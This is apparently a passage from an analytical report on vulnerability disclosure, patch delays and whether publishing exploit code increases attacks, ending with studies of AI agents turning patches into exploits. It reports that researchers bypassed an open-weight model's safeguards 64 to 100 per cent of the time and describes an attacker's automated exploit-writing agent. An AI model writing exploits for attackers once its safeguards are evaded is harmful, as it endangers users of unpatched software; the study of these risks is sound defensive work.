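Project Zero's records show that vendors fixed most flaws on time when they faced a credible threat of disclosure. Schoen (2022), a member of the team, reviewed 376 flaws that it had reported under its 90-day deadline between 2019 and 2021. Vendors had fixed 93 per cent of them. Among the fixed flaws in the main comparison, 84 per cent were fixed by the deadline, another 10 per cent within a 14-day grace period that vendors could request, and 5 per cent later. The average time to fix a flaw fell from 67 days for those reported in 2019 to 54 days for 2020 and 52 for 2021.

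The differences between vendors were larger than the change over time. Linux developers took 25 days on average to patch a flaw, Google 44, Apple 69 and Microsoft 83. Schoen suspects that Microsoft's monthly release schedule accounts for much of that time. A vendor that ships updates once a month can have a fix ready and still wait weeks to send it out.

Because Chrome, Firefox and WebKit (the engine in Apple's Safari) are built from public code, Schoen could measure the time taken to write a fix separately from the time taken to release it. Across the three, developers took about 9 days to put a fix into the public code and another 37 to ship it. For WebKit alone, the figures were 12 and 61 days. Between those two steps, an attacker watching the code could see the fix before any user had it. Disclosure pressure can make programmers write fixes faster, but most of the delay here came from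 testing and release schedules.

These figures have no comparison group. Schoen warns that vendors may treat Project Zero's reports as a special case because the team is trusted and does publish. The samples are small and the team chooses its own targets, so a change in the average may reflect a change in targets.

For flaws reported from June to December 2025, the fix times Google Project Zero lists average about 81 days, with a median of 75. Three flaws in Google's BigWave component took around 200 days. For flaws reported in 2026, Project Zero had listed 57 fixes by 3 November, with a mean of 48 days and a median of 42. The 2026 figures leave out 44 flaws that were still open and within their deadline, and a flaw reported in September could be counted only if its vendor had fixed it quickly. The drop therefore does not show that vendors nearly doubled their speed in a year. A known deadline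 also does not guarantee a patch, even when a team inside the same company sets it. Another six flaws had passed the deadline unfixed, five of them in Google's Android and Pixel products.

The weakness that Cavusoglu and colleagues predicted appears when several vendors share a flaw. Lin, Hassan and Adams studied vulnerabilities that affected several vendors' products and found that fixes came a median of 4 days after disclosure. But the median gap between the first vendor's patch and the last ranged from 35 days to more than a year. Attackers can use the first patch to work out where to look in products that are still unpatched.

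### From a patch to a protected user

All these times end when the vendor issues a fix. Google Project Zero also tries to record when each fix first reached a user's device, but for 46 of the 57 fixes in 2026 the entry is "Unknown". In one case from 2025, Samsung issued a fix on 7 October, and the first phone known to have received it did so on 28 October.

Organisations then have to install the patches they receive, and recent surveys find them slow and perhaps getting slower. CyberScoop reported that Verizon examined more than 13,000 organisations for its 2026 breach report and found that the median time to patch a vulnerability fully was 43 days, up from 32 the year before. In 2025, organisations had fully fixed only 26 per cent of the flaws on the US government's list of those known to have been exploited, down from 38 per cent.

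The rating agency Moody's found longer delays. *Exploited Flaws Typically Take Three Months to Patch, Moody's Finds* (Poireault, 2026) reports that half of known exploited flaws were still open 87 days after disclosure, compared with a median of 107 days for flaws with no known exploitation. Moody's published this in October 2026, but the data come from February and cover flaws disclosed over the previous two years, so they mostly predate the 2026 surge in AI-found vulnerabilities. Earlier Moody's figures, in SecureWorld's *Corporate Perimeter Hygiene Lags Behind AI Threats, Report Shows*, give about 59 days for the most urgent group, flaws that criminals had used to plant ransomware.

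The medians of 43 and 87 days measure different things. Verizon's figure probably covers only flaws that somebody eventually patched, because if organisations fully fixed only a quarter of the exploited flaws, a median that included the unfixed ones would be longer than 43 days. Moody's looked at companies whose debt it rates, not a sample of all organisations. Both figures still show that installation takes weeks or months, even for flaws that attackers are already using.

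This changes the earlier example, which assumed that losses stopped on the day of the patch. Suppose customers take another 30 days on average to install it, and attackers work out the flaw from the patch as soon as it appears. Losses in every row of the table then rise by $1.2 million, which is twice the original total under secrecy. Cutting the vendor's time by 30 days would still help, but less than getting customers to install the patch promptly, and publicity aimed at the vendor may not make them install it any sooner. In the Moody's data, exploited flaws were dealt with faster than others, by 20 days at the median, which suggests that evidence of real attacks makes administrators act somewhat faster.

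A company that runs a chatbot on its own servers has hardly any delay between having a fix and installing it, so pressure from disclosure could speed up patching more than it does for an ordinary software vendor, provided the company has a clean model to switch to. The software figures may overstate how quickly people would replace altered models they have downloaded, since operating systems and browsers have automatic updates and a model file on somebody's server usually does not.

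### When vendors have more reports than they can handle

The model of a vendor weighing costs assumes that the vendor could patch faster by spending more, but many open-source projects depend on a few volunteers, and AI has greatly increased the number of reports they receive. In April 2026 Anthropic started Project Glasswing, which gives industry and open-source partners access to its Claude Mythos model to look for flaws in important software. Anthropic also scans open-source projects itself and reports what it finds. By 2 November, according to Anthropic, it had disclosed 5,087 vulnerabilities to 680 projects and knew of patches for 629 of the vulnerabilities, or about 12 per cent.

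In *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), Patrick Garrity of the security firm VulnCheck counted 37,966 findings in Anthropic's public ledger, only 217 of them marked as fixed. Between early September and early November, the ledger grew by nearly 12,000 findings and 15 fixes. Over the same weeks, the number of findings marked as duplicates rose from 2 to 1,670. Garrity attributes this rise to other people finding and fixing the flaws while the reports waited.

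Most of the findings had never reached a maintainer, so nobody outside Anthropic could have fixed them in response. The fix rate of below 1 per cent (217 of 37,966) is therefore the wrong figure for judging maintainers. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), a German check of VulnCheck's count, found that part of the criticism was right and part rested on a misreading of Anthropic's figures. It also notes that the ledger covers only open-source software, so it leaves out flaws that companies such as Microsoft and Cisco find and fix in their own products. The 12 per cent is a fairer number, but it doesn't measure speed, because many of the reports were recent.

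Some of the reports were also of little use to the people who received them. Garrity tracked 34 reports that Anthropic's scanner had sent to the maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data. The maintainers rejected 19 as not being vulnerabilities, rated six as low in severity and had yet to assess the other nine. Even the rejected reports took time to check. Anthropic says that finding flaws has become much easier and that the bottleneck is people's capacity to check reports and to design and deploy patches.

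In the example, a long queue raises C(t), the cost of being ready by a given day. If that cost quadruples, the vendor that used to meet a 45-day deadline now finds it cheaper to miss it and patch on day 60. Customers then lose $1.05 million, compared with $1.2 million if the flaw had stayed secret until the patch on day 120. Most of the deadline's benefit is gone, and the flaw is public without a patch from day 45 to day 60. Under those conditions, a maintainer may gain more from a tested patch attached to the report than from an earlier publication date.

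## What publishing exploit code does to the number and timing of attacks

The patching studies measured what happens once a flaw is public, whether or not anyone has published exploit code for it. The best-known evidence on the effect of the code comes from two reports by Kenna Security, whose software helped companies decide which vulnerabilities to fix first, and the Cyentia Institute, a research firm that analysed Kenna's data. They found that attacks came earlier when code appeared before a patch, and that flaws with public code drew many times more attacks than those without. Both findings are correlations, and the first is probably due in part to how the reports measured time.

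### The 473 exploited flaws of 2019

Kenna Security and the Cyentia Institute's *Prioritization to Prediction, Volume 6* examined the more than 18,000 vulnerabilities added in 2019 to the CVE List, the public catalogue of known flaws. Six sources of attack records, including intrusion detection systems that watch network traffic for known attack patterns, showed attacks on 473 of them by mid-2020. For three-quarters of those 473, fewer than one organisation in 11,000 detected an attack within six months.

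The analysts compared flaws whose exploit code appeared before the patch with flaws whose code appeared after it. Counting from the day of the patch, attacks came 47 days earlier on average when the code came first.

The study also compared attackers' progress with defenders'. It measured attackers' progress on a flaw as the share of all organisations ever to detect an attack on it that had done so by a given date, and defenders' progress as the share of vulnerable machines fixed by then. Attackers were ahead for about 9 of the 15 months studied, and for 12 of the 15 when exploit code preceded the patch. But one share counts organisations and the other counts machines, and a flaw that reached ten organisations in total counts as much as one that reached thousands, so the comparison is a poor measure of how much damage attackers did.

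Events followed no standard order. The most common sequence fitted only 16 per cent of the flaws, and in 21 per cent of cases attacks began before any exploit code was public. The report did not determine what caused the 47-day shift, but it proposed three explanations to test on more data.

### Three explanations

Kenna Security and the Cyentia Institute's *Prioritization to Prediction, Volume 7* (2021) covers 59,695 vulnerabilities published from 2017 to 2020, with repair records from nearly 500 organisations and 13 million machines. The shift averaged 98 days, with a median of 90. It was larger than the earlier 47 days partly because the analysts watched for longer. The gap between the two groups widens over time, so neither 47 nor 98 days is a constant.

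The first explanation was that early code helps defenders by making them fix flaws sooner. The report rejected this because organisations fixed flaws slightly more slowly when the code came before the patch. In the first year, they took an average of 63 days to fix a flaw when the code came first and 53 when the patch did, though these averages are approximate because many flaws were still open when the data ended. Fixing half of the affected machines took 112 days when the code came first, compared with 97 when the patch did.

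The report measured how long customers took to install patches from the day each flaw was published, so its times include any wait for the patch to be released. Patches may have come later for flaws in the code-first group. The report also concludes that early code does not make vendors release patches sooner, but it did not test this, since its figures describe customers installing patches.

The report also rejected the second explanation, that public code helps people notice attacks. Security companies write signatures, patterns that let their products recognise a particular attack, and public code might let them write these sooner, so attacks would seem to start earlier when only detection had improved. For 17 per cent of flaws, the first recorded attack fell on the day the signature went live, so some of those dates may show only when detection began. But that day accounted for less than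 0.2 per cent of all recorded attack activity, and signatures tended to arrive later when code had preceded the patch.

The 0.2 per cent figure is weak evidence. If activity were spread evenly over the two years of data, each day would account for about 0.14 per cent of the total. So if attackers had been active at a steady rate before the signature existed, its first day would have looked much like any other. The timing of the signatures is a better reason for doubting that early code sped up detection.

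That left the third explanation, that early code brings earlier attacks. Among exploited flaws, those with public code saw nearly 15 times as much attack activity as those without, and six times as many organisations detected it. Some kinds of flaw need no special code to exploit, so the analysts repeated the comparison for flaws that let an attacker run programs on someone else's machine, and the gap rose to nearly 30 times. In Help Net Security's *When exploit code precedes a patch, attackers gain a massive head start*, Wade Baker, a partner at Cyentia, plausibly suggested that once hacking tools include the code, attackers can find and attack weak systems faster and with less effort.

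### How often flaws with public code are exploited

Exploit code existed for 6.5 per cent of the 59,695 flaws. Attackers exploited 3.7 per cent, and 1.3 per cent had both code and recorded attacks. The table below shows these percentages as approximate counts.

| | Recorded attacks | No recorded attacks | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public exploit code | 776 | 3,104 | 3,880 |
| No known public code | 1,433 | 54,382 | 55,815 |
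| Total | 2,209 | 57,486 | 59,695 |

Recorded attacks exploited 776 of the 3,880 flaws with public exploit code, or 20 per cent, and 1,433 of the 55,815 without it, or about 2.6 per cent. A flaw with public code was nearly eight times as likely to be exploited, but almost two-thirds of the exploited flaws had no known public code.

By the table's figures, the code could also explain at most 31 per cent of all exploited flaws. At the 2.6 per cent rate, attackers would have exploited about 100 of the 3,880 flaws anyway, which leaves 676 that the code could account for. The code could have a much larger effect on the volume of attacks. If the 15-fold figure is an average per flaw, the third of exploited flaws that had code received about nine-tenths of all the activity. Any harm from publishing code would then come mainly from an increase in the number of attacks, and less from the exploitation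 of additional flaws.

Other counts confirm that attackers use only a small share of published flaws. *Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS)* (2019) also found that 3.7 per cent were attacked within a year of publication. More recent counts are lower, including those in *Why Early Visibility Matters* (2025) by Tenable, which sells vulnerability scanners, and Mosk's *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (2026), a study of Project Glasswing.

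| Flaws counted | Number | With public code | Exploited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kenna Security and the Cyentia Institute, 1999 to 2017 | 94,077 | 22.4% | 1.8% |
| *Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS)*, June 2016 to June 2018 | 25,159 | – | 3.7% |
| Kenna Security and the Cyentia Institute, 2017 to 2020 | 59,695 | 6.5% | 3.7% |
| Tenable, January 2024 to September 2025 | 63,862 | 2.6% | 0.5% |
| Mosk, January 2024 to March 2026 (four groups added together) | about 103,000 | about 4.5% | about 1.6% |

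The last two rows cover much the same period, but their exploitation rates differ threefold, so much of the variation comes from which lists and sensors the researchers used. The link between published code and attacks varies less. In the 1999 to 2017 data, attackers exploited 5.4 per cent of flaws with published code and 0.8 per cent of those without, a ratio of about seven.

Tenable found that 56 per cent of published exploit code came out within a week of the flaw's disclosure, although a few very late cases raised the average to 43 days. But adding up Mosk's four groups shows that about 43 per cent of the exploited flaws were already under attack when they were published, so code released after publication cannot have started those attacks.

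Early attacks have not increased in proportion to the recent surge in newly found flaws. *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild* (Poireault, 2026) reports VulnCheck figures for the first half of 2026. Attackers exploited roughly 200 flaws within 31 days of publication, about as many as before, and the overall exploitation rate was about 1.3 per cent.

### Why the gap does not measure the effect of code

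Both Kenna reports counted the days to an attack from the day of the patch, which alone can make attacks seem to come earlier when exploit code precedes the patch. Suppose that for each of two flaws, code appears 30 days after the flaw becomes public and attacks start on day 60. One vendor releases a patch on day 10 and the other on day 50. The first flaw falls in the patch-first group, with attacks 50 days after the patch. The second falls in the code-first group, with attacks 10 days after the patch. Attacks therefore appear to come 40 days earlier in the code-first group, although they started on the same day for both flaws. Users of the second product are still worse off, because their patch came later.

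Attacks can also lead researchers to publish exploit code, because they have more reason to study and demonstrate a flaw once it is being used against real companies. Code and attacks would then appear close together in the records even if no attacker ever ran the published version.

A more general problem is that a flaw worth attacking is also worth writing exploit code for. This alone could produce the whole eightfold gap, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose 1,000 of 10,000 flaws are attractive because they are easy to use and affect popular software. Attackers exploit 30 per cent of the attractive flaws and 1 per cent of the rest, whether or not exploit code is public.

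| | Attractive flaws | Other flaws | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number | 1,000 | 9,000 | 10,000 |
| With public code | 400 | 200 | 600 |
| Exploited, with code | 120 | 2 | 122 |
| Exploited, without code | 180 | 88 | 268 |

In this example, code has no effect on attacks, yet attackers exploit 20 per cent of flaws with code (122 of 600) and 2.9 per cent of those without (268 of 9,400), almost exactly as in the real data. The real effect is unlikely to be zero, but the base rates can't show how big it is. Kenna Security and the Cyentia Institute reasoned similarly in the first report. Exploit code becomes much more common around the day of a patch, and they thought a shared realisation that the flaw mattered was a more likely explanation than one event causing the other.

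The 15-fold figure comes from sensors that record attempts but don't always show who made them. Companies hire testers to attack their own networks, and according to the first report, some of its detections came from such exercises. Testers can run public code as easily as criminals can, so they may account for some of the extra activity.

The second report also uses its terms inconsistently. Its chart legends sort flaws by when exploit code was published, but several captions and one passage describe the same groups as flaws "exploited" before or after the patch. If the captions were right, the 98-day result would be nearly circular, since flaws that attackers used before the patch were bound to show earlier attacks. The legends are probably correct, but the same confusion has caused errors in other data. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy (2026) found in *Exploited Before It Was Fixed?* that 40 per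 cent of the exploitation dates in their first measurement were the dates on which code was published. Correcting this and removing the affected entries cut the number of flaws apparently exploited before disclosure from 458 to 86.

Kenna commissioned both reports and supplied most of the data. It had a commercial interest in showing that exploit code is an important warning sign, because its product ranked vulnerabilities by risk of attack. Cyentia did the analysis independently, and the reports describe their methods openly enough for readers to find these faults. But the second report's claim to have "ruled out all other hypotheses" is wrong, because Cyentia tested two alternatives and did not test whether attractive flaws draw both exploit code and attacks.

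### Studies that come closer to cause

Academic researchers have mostly studied disclosure in general, with exploit code as one part of it. *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* (Mitra and Ransbotham, 2015) compared flaws announced to everyone at once with flaws first reported privately, using 2.4 billion alerts from intrusion detection systems at 960 firms. According to a seminar summary from Temple University, the alerts dated from 2006 and 2007, and the researchers matched them to each flaw's characteristics in a government database.

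Immediate public disclosure brought attacks sooner, raised the risk of a first attack on any given day and spread attacks to more firms, but the total number of attacks hardly changed. An earlier conference paper, *The Impact of Immediate Disclosure on Attack Diffusion and Volume*, which also drew on data from 960 clients of a security company, found a slight fall in the total. Ransbotham and Mitra wrote in LSE Business Review that attacks on publicly disclosed flaws also ended sooner. They took this as a sign that disclosure had sped up defences, and declined to conclude that private reporting was better.

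These results make it less likely that publishing code multiplies attacks by anything close to 15, but they don't settle the matter, because a public announcement may or may not include code. Disclosure had a greater effect in periods when many other flaws were being reported, perhaps because attackers take advantage of overworked security staff. If that still holds, publishing without warning is riskier in 2026 than in years with fewer reported flaws.

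A simple model shows where code would make a difference. In Arora, Nandkumar and Telang (2006), in *Does information security attack frequency increase with vulnerability disclosure?*, an attacker who launches k attacks expects a profit of

k × (r × n × u − c) − F

where n is the share of machines with the flaw, u is the share of those still unpatched, r is the value of each success, c is the cost of each attempt, and F is the fixed cost of writing or obtaining exploit code. (The letters are simplified from the original.) A public description tells more people that the flaw exists. Publishing code lowers F. If a campaign would earn $5,000 before that cost, somebody who could write the code for $3,000 would attack anyway, while somebody for whom it would cost $20,000 attacks only if the code is free. A patch gradually lowers u and makes the attack less worthwhile for both.

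Arora, Nandkumar and Telang tested the effects of disclosure and patching with 14 honeypots, decoy computers with no legitimate visitors, so any traffic to them is suspicious. They recorded attacks on 328 randomly chosen flaws during nine periods between November 2002 and December 2003. Attacks jumped and then slowly declined when a patch revealed an unpublished flaw, but fell when a vendor patched a flaw that was already public. The jump suggests that attackers can learn enough from a patch alone to act. This evidence is old, from a time when people installed patches more slowly.

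Mosk's much more recent study covers an increase in the supply of exploit code. The 13 large American firms that received Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview through Project Glasswing began disclosing far more flaws. The number of their flaws with public exploit code rose by about two-thirds relative to 26 large firms outside China that did not yet have access. The number that attackers exploited within three months stayed at about 6.5 a month. Mosk suggests that attackers have limited capacity and choose the most rewarding flaws available.

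This is weaker evidence that code is harmless than it seems. The firms had been disclosing about 11 flaws a month for which code appeared within three months, so a two-thirds rise adds roughly seven a month. Even if attackers exploited 20 per cent of the additional flaws, the number exploited each month would rise only from 6.5 to about 8. Mosk says the counts can rule out a doubling of attacks but not a moderate change.

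Some individual cases leave little doubt that published exploit code led to attacks. Bonderud (2016) describes a flaw in Internet Explorer that attackers had used against selected targets in South Korea before Microsoft fixed it. After the patch, the security firm Theori wrote a working exploit, which ended up on the code-sharing site GitHub. The criminals behind Neutrino, a tool for attacking visitors to web pages, then copied it almost unchanged. The skilled attackers in South Korea had not needed Theori's code, but the criminals who copied it could attack many more people. One case cannot show how often this happens, or how long Neutrino's makers would have needed to write their own exploit.

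### Before and after the patch

Researchers publish most exploit code after the patch comes out. For *The State of Exploit Development* (2020), Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, looked up patch dates for 500 severe flaws with public exploit code. The code came out before the patch in 14 per cent of cases and within a month after it in 50 per cent. Kenna Security and the Cyentia Institute found that, among the exploited flaws of 2019, 24 per cent of the code came out before the patch.

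If exploit code is published before a patch, anyone who can run it can attack users, who have nothing to install, though they may be able to switch off the affected feature. This argument against publishing early does not depend on the disputed 98 days. Publishing the code might put pressure on the vendor and warn users, but a description of the attack may do both.

The harm done by code released after the patch is harder to estimate. The 47-day and 98-day comparisons use flaws with post-patch code as the safer group, so they don't show what would have happened without any code. The 15-fold figure combines code released before and after the patch. The Kenna data do show how many machines remain exposed. In the first report, organisations had fixed half of their affected machines about a month after a patch and 80 per cent after about five months. Code released on the day of the patch can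 therefore be used against nearly all of the affected machines, while code released five months later can be used against about a fifth. For this reason, both reports suggested leaving more time between releasing the patch and publishing the code.

When developers have no fix for a training attack, waiting a month or a year to publish the exploit code does not by itself reduce the number of developers exposed. There is also no patch date from which to count a waiting period. An author can still wait for a fix or a usable detector, but may have no idea when one will arrive.

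### The case for publishing code

Many security professionals think that withholding exploit code hurts defenders more than attackers. Douglas McKee, who directs vulnerability intelligence at the security company Rapid7, makes this argument in SC Media's *The case for publishing proof-of-concept code in an AI world*. He says capable attackers will write their own exploits if a flaw is valuable enough. Defenders need the code to test whether their systems would detect or stop the attack, and they can use AI to turn it into detection rules, sometimes within seconds. McKee accepts that unskilled attackers also run public code. In his opening example, from December 2025, attackers used published code for a flaw called React2Shell against more than 50 organisations within hours. Rapid7 has an interest in the debate because it maintains Metasploit, a widely used collection of exploit code.

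The claim about detection rules now has some direct evidence. Shoaib, Suh and colleagues (2026), in *Set an Exploit to Catch an Exploit*, studied 45 flaws with public exploit code, mostly in web applications. Detection rules were eventually published for 37 of them, and in 33 of those cases the exploit code came out first, by a median of 22 days. The team then built Encore, a program that reads exploit code without running it and writes rules for searching an organisation's logs.

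Encore's rules detected attacks on 43 of the 45 flaws in logs of attacks made with other people's code. For 12 flaws, the rules could identify the attack itself, and they raised no false alarms on 27,081 harmless requests. For the other 31, they could only point an analyst to suspicious requests for the vulnerable part of a website. The public descriptions of the flaws contained 5 of the 136 specific values, such as web addresses and file names, that the rules searched for. Code can therefore give defenders many details that a short description leaves out, although a research paper usually explains its method far more fully than a vulnerability catalogue entry.

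The 22-day lag shows how much time a tool like Encore could save, but it also shows that public code had not led to public rules quickly in the past. Similarly, Kenna Security and the Cyentia Institute found that signatures came later when code preceded the patch. They suspected that coordinated disclosure had given security companies an earlier start on flaws that were patched before code came out. If so, researchers can get much of this benefit by sending code privately to the people who write the rules, and Encore would work just as well on code received that way.

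Exploit code also proves that a flaw is real. *Real-World Usability of Vulnerability Proof-of-Concepts* (Dang, Li and colleagues, 2025) calls it crucial for confirming vulnerabilities, weeding out false reports and showing how serious the threat is. A vendor can do all of this with code attached to a private report. Publishing the code has a further benefit when the vendor denies the flaw, as Microsoft did with pwdump, or when customers need to check for themselves.

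Private sharing leaves out most security analysts, because few of them would be on a researcher's list of trusted contacts. *SecurePoC* (El Yadmani, The and Gadyatskaya, 2025) notes that analysts learn from each other's published code and use it to assess systems and rehearse attacks. If a researcher publishes nothing, these analysts are left to search through code posted by strangers, some of which is malicious code presented as a demonstration.

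## How long a description without code holds attackers back

Withholding exploit code protects people only until somebody else writes it. For most of the history of software security, that took an expert days or weeks, even with the vendor's patch to work from. AI agents, programs in which a language model runs commands and acts on the results by itself, can now do much of this work in hours. A researcher who describes a training attack but withholds the code needs to know whether agents can also write that code from the description.

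### What an attacker has to rebuild

A patch shows what the vendor changed in a program but not why, and the security fix may be mixed in with many unrelated changes. An advisory, the vendor's short public notice, usually names the product, the type of flaw and its severity, but the reader still has to find the flaw. A research paper explains its method at length but may leave out small choices that made the method work.

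An attacker works out from a patch what the vendor repaired, then looks for an input that makes the unpatched program fail, often by crashing. Turning a crash into control of the machine is normally the hardest part, because modern systems have several protections against it. If the vendor doesn't publish its source code, the attacker has to work from machine code, which lacks the names and comments that programmers rely on.

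Few people could quickly write an exploit for a patched flaw. Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026) recall in *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* that the WannaCry worm struck in 2017, 59 days after Microsoft patched the flaw it used. The public exploit for Citrix Bleed, a 2023 flaw in Citrix's networking products, took about two weeks. In a 2020 analysis by the security company Mandiant, 16 of 25 patched flaws took a month or more to exploit. The 98-day shift in Kenna's records comes from the same period, so it is a poor guide to how fast attackers work now.

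### From a patch to an exploit in hours

Xiao and colleagues at Anthropic gave six of the company's models 18 security patches for the part of Firefox that runs JavaScript. For each patch, a model received the changed code, Mozilla's severity rating, and working copies of the program from before and after the fix. The model had no internet access and none of Mozilla's notes on the flaw. An exploit counted only if it worked on the old copy and failed on the patched one.

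Claude Mythos Preview, then Anthropic's most capable model, crashed the unpatched copy for 14 of the 18 patches and built working exploits for eight. The first exploit took just under an hour, and all eight were ready in about 12 hours. Mozilla had published the first of these fixes 18 days before it released the version of Firefox that contained it. An attacker with the same model could therefore have had more than two weeks before ordinary users could install the update. Claude Opus 4.8, a model on general sale, built two exploits.

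The second test was harder because Microsoft keeps the source code of Windows private. It used 21 patches for flaws that let someone with an ordinary account take full control of a machine. Mythos Preview triggered 18 of the flaws within six hours. It then built eight complete exploits for $15,700, or about $2,000 each, and no other model completed one. Microsoft had rated 14 of the 21 flaws as less likely or unlikely to be exploited, yet Mythos Preview triggered 13 of those 14. Ratings based on what human experts find difficult no longer reliably predict how long an attack will take to build.

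The tests were simpler than a real attack, in which a criminal also has to find victims, deliver the exploit and avoid detection. The Firefox exploits ran against the JavaScript engine alone, so an attacker would still have to get past the browser's other protections. The Windows exploits help only someone who can already run programs on the machine. The researchers also switched off the models' safeguards and reported the fastest of several attempts.

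In both of Xiao and colleagues' tests, fewer than half of the patches led to an exploit, and the Firefox set took 12 hours. These results support a weaker claim than their conclusion that one person could turn a month of patches into working exploits in an afternoon. Even so, an exploit ready in 12 hours will reach most users before the patch does. Windows Autopatch, Microsoft's service for updating company machines, typically takes seven days to offer a patch to 90 per cent of them.

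*AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) describes a more realistic test, in which the research group Epoch AI asked GLM 5.3 to build a web page that reads a file from a visitor's computer. Anyone can download GLM 5.3, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in August 2026. The model succeeded against all six versions of Firefox released between 17 September and 26 October, using only what was public when each version came out. Each attack cost about $1,000 in computing. The team allowed up to 48 hours per attack, and the fastest took 12.

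The $1,000 is the cost of one more attack once the preparation is done. Ament and colleagues spent more than $100,000 on the Firefox work, including building a realistic test environment, and about another $100,000 on Google's Chrome browser without a single success. The patch alone was not enough to attack the most recent Firefox versions. Those attacks also needed a second, unpublished flaw, which Mozilla fixed on 27 October after the team reported it.

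A vulnerability report often gives an attacker information other than a patch. *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, May 2026) tested whether agents could build exploits from a written description of a flaw, an input that triggers it and the source code, but without the patch. With two hours per flaw and standard defences switched off, Mythos Preview exploited 157 of 898 flaws and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 exploited 120. Switching the defences on reduced the success rate substantially. GPT-5.5 cost an average of about $35 per flaw attempted, or roughly $260 per successful exploit.

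The best agent exploited fewer than a fifth of the flaws, so in the spring of 2026 withholding exploit code could still delay attackers considerably. The delay is probably shorter now. GPT-5.5 did best on flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, but exploited only 22 of the 193 tested. By November, according to EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Cyber Identified 81 Previously Unknown Firefox Vulnerabilities, OpenAI Says* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber had reproduced 1,724 Linux kernel flaws and built 948 working exploits. The two tests used different flaws and conditions, so the figures show a large improvement but not its exact size.

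### When a rumour is enough

Some flaws are so easy to find that a vague description is enough to locate them. On 22 August 2026 Anil Madhavapeddy, a Cambridge professor who helps maintain the programming language OCaml, released a fix for a web software library. The flaw could let a visitor reach files outside the folder the server was supposed to share. In *Just a rumour of a bug is enough* (2026), he reports that his own agents could find it from only a rough description. An attacker who overheard a conversation about it could have done the same before any patch was public.

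Madhavapeddy also saw requests that matched the flaw arrive at his own website soon after he posted the fix for discussion. Software developer Willison (2026) quotes him as putting the delay at about ten minutes. Madhavapeddy took this as evidence that automated programs watch public code for fixes. But scanners constantly try this familiar kind of attack on websites, so some of the requests may have been unrelated to the fix.

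In September, the security writer Bruce Schneier drew attention to the case in *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline* (2026). He quotes Willison's view that open-source projects will need new procedures, because the usual practice of fixing a flaw quietly and announcing it later depends on hints being harmless. That conclusion is fair for flaws like Madhavapeddy's example, which was of a well-known type and in a fairly small body of code, and his agents knew which project to search. The low success rates in Wang and colleagues' test show that a full description, even with an input that triggers the flaw, may not be enough for a harder one.

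If a training attack is an obvious combination of familiar ideas, announcing in a talk, abstract or social media post that it works may give a capable reader most of what they need. Withholding the code then provides very little protection.

### How quickly attackers now act

Reports from victims and security companies add to the laboratory results by showing some of what attackers have actually done. Digital Today, a South Korean news site, reported that attackers used a flaw in Langflow, a tool for building AI agents, 20 hours after disclosure. They used a flaw in Marimo, another piece of software, after 9 hours and 41 minutes. These times come from striking cases and are not averages.

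M-Trends, Google's annual report on attacks, puts the mean time to exploit at minus seven days, according to a reader's comment under Schneier's post. The mean can be negative because attackers exploit some flaws before a patch exists. Withholding exploit code cannot delay attackers who already have their own, so an average that includes them is a poor measure of what withholding achieves.

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) attributes faster discovery and exploitation of flaws to AI. The monthly number of newly disclosed flaws rose from 5,045 in January to 10,740 in August, according to Greig (2026), in *Google*. Attackers exploited 141 flaws in those eight months, compared with 127 in all of 2025, so the monthly rate rose by about two-thirds. Google's analysts attribute most of this increase to quick attacks on particular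 high-risk flaws. They think attackers may find it easier to have AI study patches, advisories and published code than to look for new flaws.

The evidence for that explanation is mixed. *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (Markovic, 2026), which draws on the same analysis, reports that attacks on flaws unknown to the vendor also rose, from an average of 8 a month in 2025 to 22 in August. But VulnCheck's figures for the first half of 2026 showed no rise in the number of flaws exploited within a month of publication. The two companies count different things, and neither can say how many of the attacks used AI-written exploits.

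In the autumn, Google found more direct evidence on a server that an attacker had left exposed. The server held a system called exploit_agent, which compared popular web applications before and after each patch, looked for the flaw the patch fixed, wrote an exploit and ran it. The server also held data stolen from victims, and the operator seemed most interested in French websites. Riley (2026), in *Google says an AI framework turned security patches into exploits*, notes that two months earlier Google had seen no fully automatic system of this kind used against real targets.

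Riley also describes two flaws in PaperCut, software that manages office printers. Attackers were exploiting them in late August, before disclosure. Within a day of disclosure, researchers had used language models to build working exploits. Four days after disclosure, another campaign, which probably also used language models, hit hundreds of organisations. The original attackers didn't need a public description, but the later ones may have relied on it, and they didn't need published code.

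AI also produces many exploits that don't work. Markovic reports that defenders now have to deal with a flood of them, and these can waste their time. They are a minor problem for attackers, who can run each one against a copy of the target and see at once that it fails.

### Who can use the best agents

An attacker who cannot write an exploit also needs access to a capable model that will write it. When Wang and colleagues left OpenAI's usual safety filters on, the filters blocked every attempt that GPT-5.5 made with the standard instructions. Anthropic at first limited Mythos Preview to selected organisations. Restrictions like these can make withholding code effective for longer, since such an attacker may also be unable to get the exploit from a model.

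The protection lasts until a similar model becomes available without safeguards. Barry estimates in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that GLM 5.3, an open-weight model (one whose parameters anyone can download), roughly matches the best closed models from six to seven months earlier. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) used simple methods to bypass its safeguards between 64 and 100 per cent of the time. They work for Anthropic, which competes with GLM 5.3's developer, Z.ai, but Ament and colleagues also met no refusals from any provider when they used the model to attack Firefox.

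AI models' safeguards may do even less to stop someone from rebuilding a training attack than from rebuilding an exploit. Exploit code is often recognisable, but most of the code for a training attack is ordinary code for preparing data, training a model and measuring its behaviour. A request to repeat a published experiment could come from a student, a defender or a criminal. Developers could train their models to refuse the harmful parts, but the models might then also refuse researchers who build defences.

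### Rebuilding a machine-learning paper

OpenAI's *PaperBench*, from April 2025, measured how well AI agents could repeat machine-learning research from the text of a paper. It used 20 papers from a leading 2024 conference, and the papers' writers helped divide each replication into small tasks, 8,316 in all. An agent had to write the code without seeing the original, run the experiments and obtain similar results. The best agent, built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 21 per cent on average.

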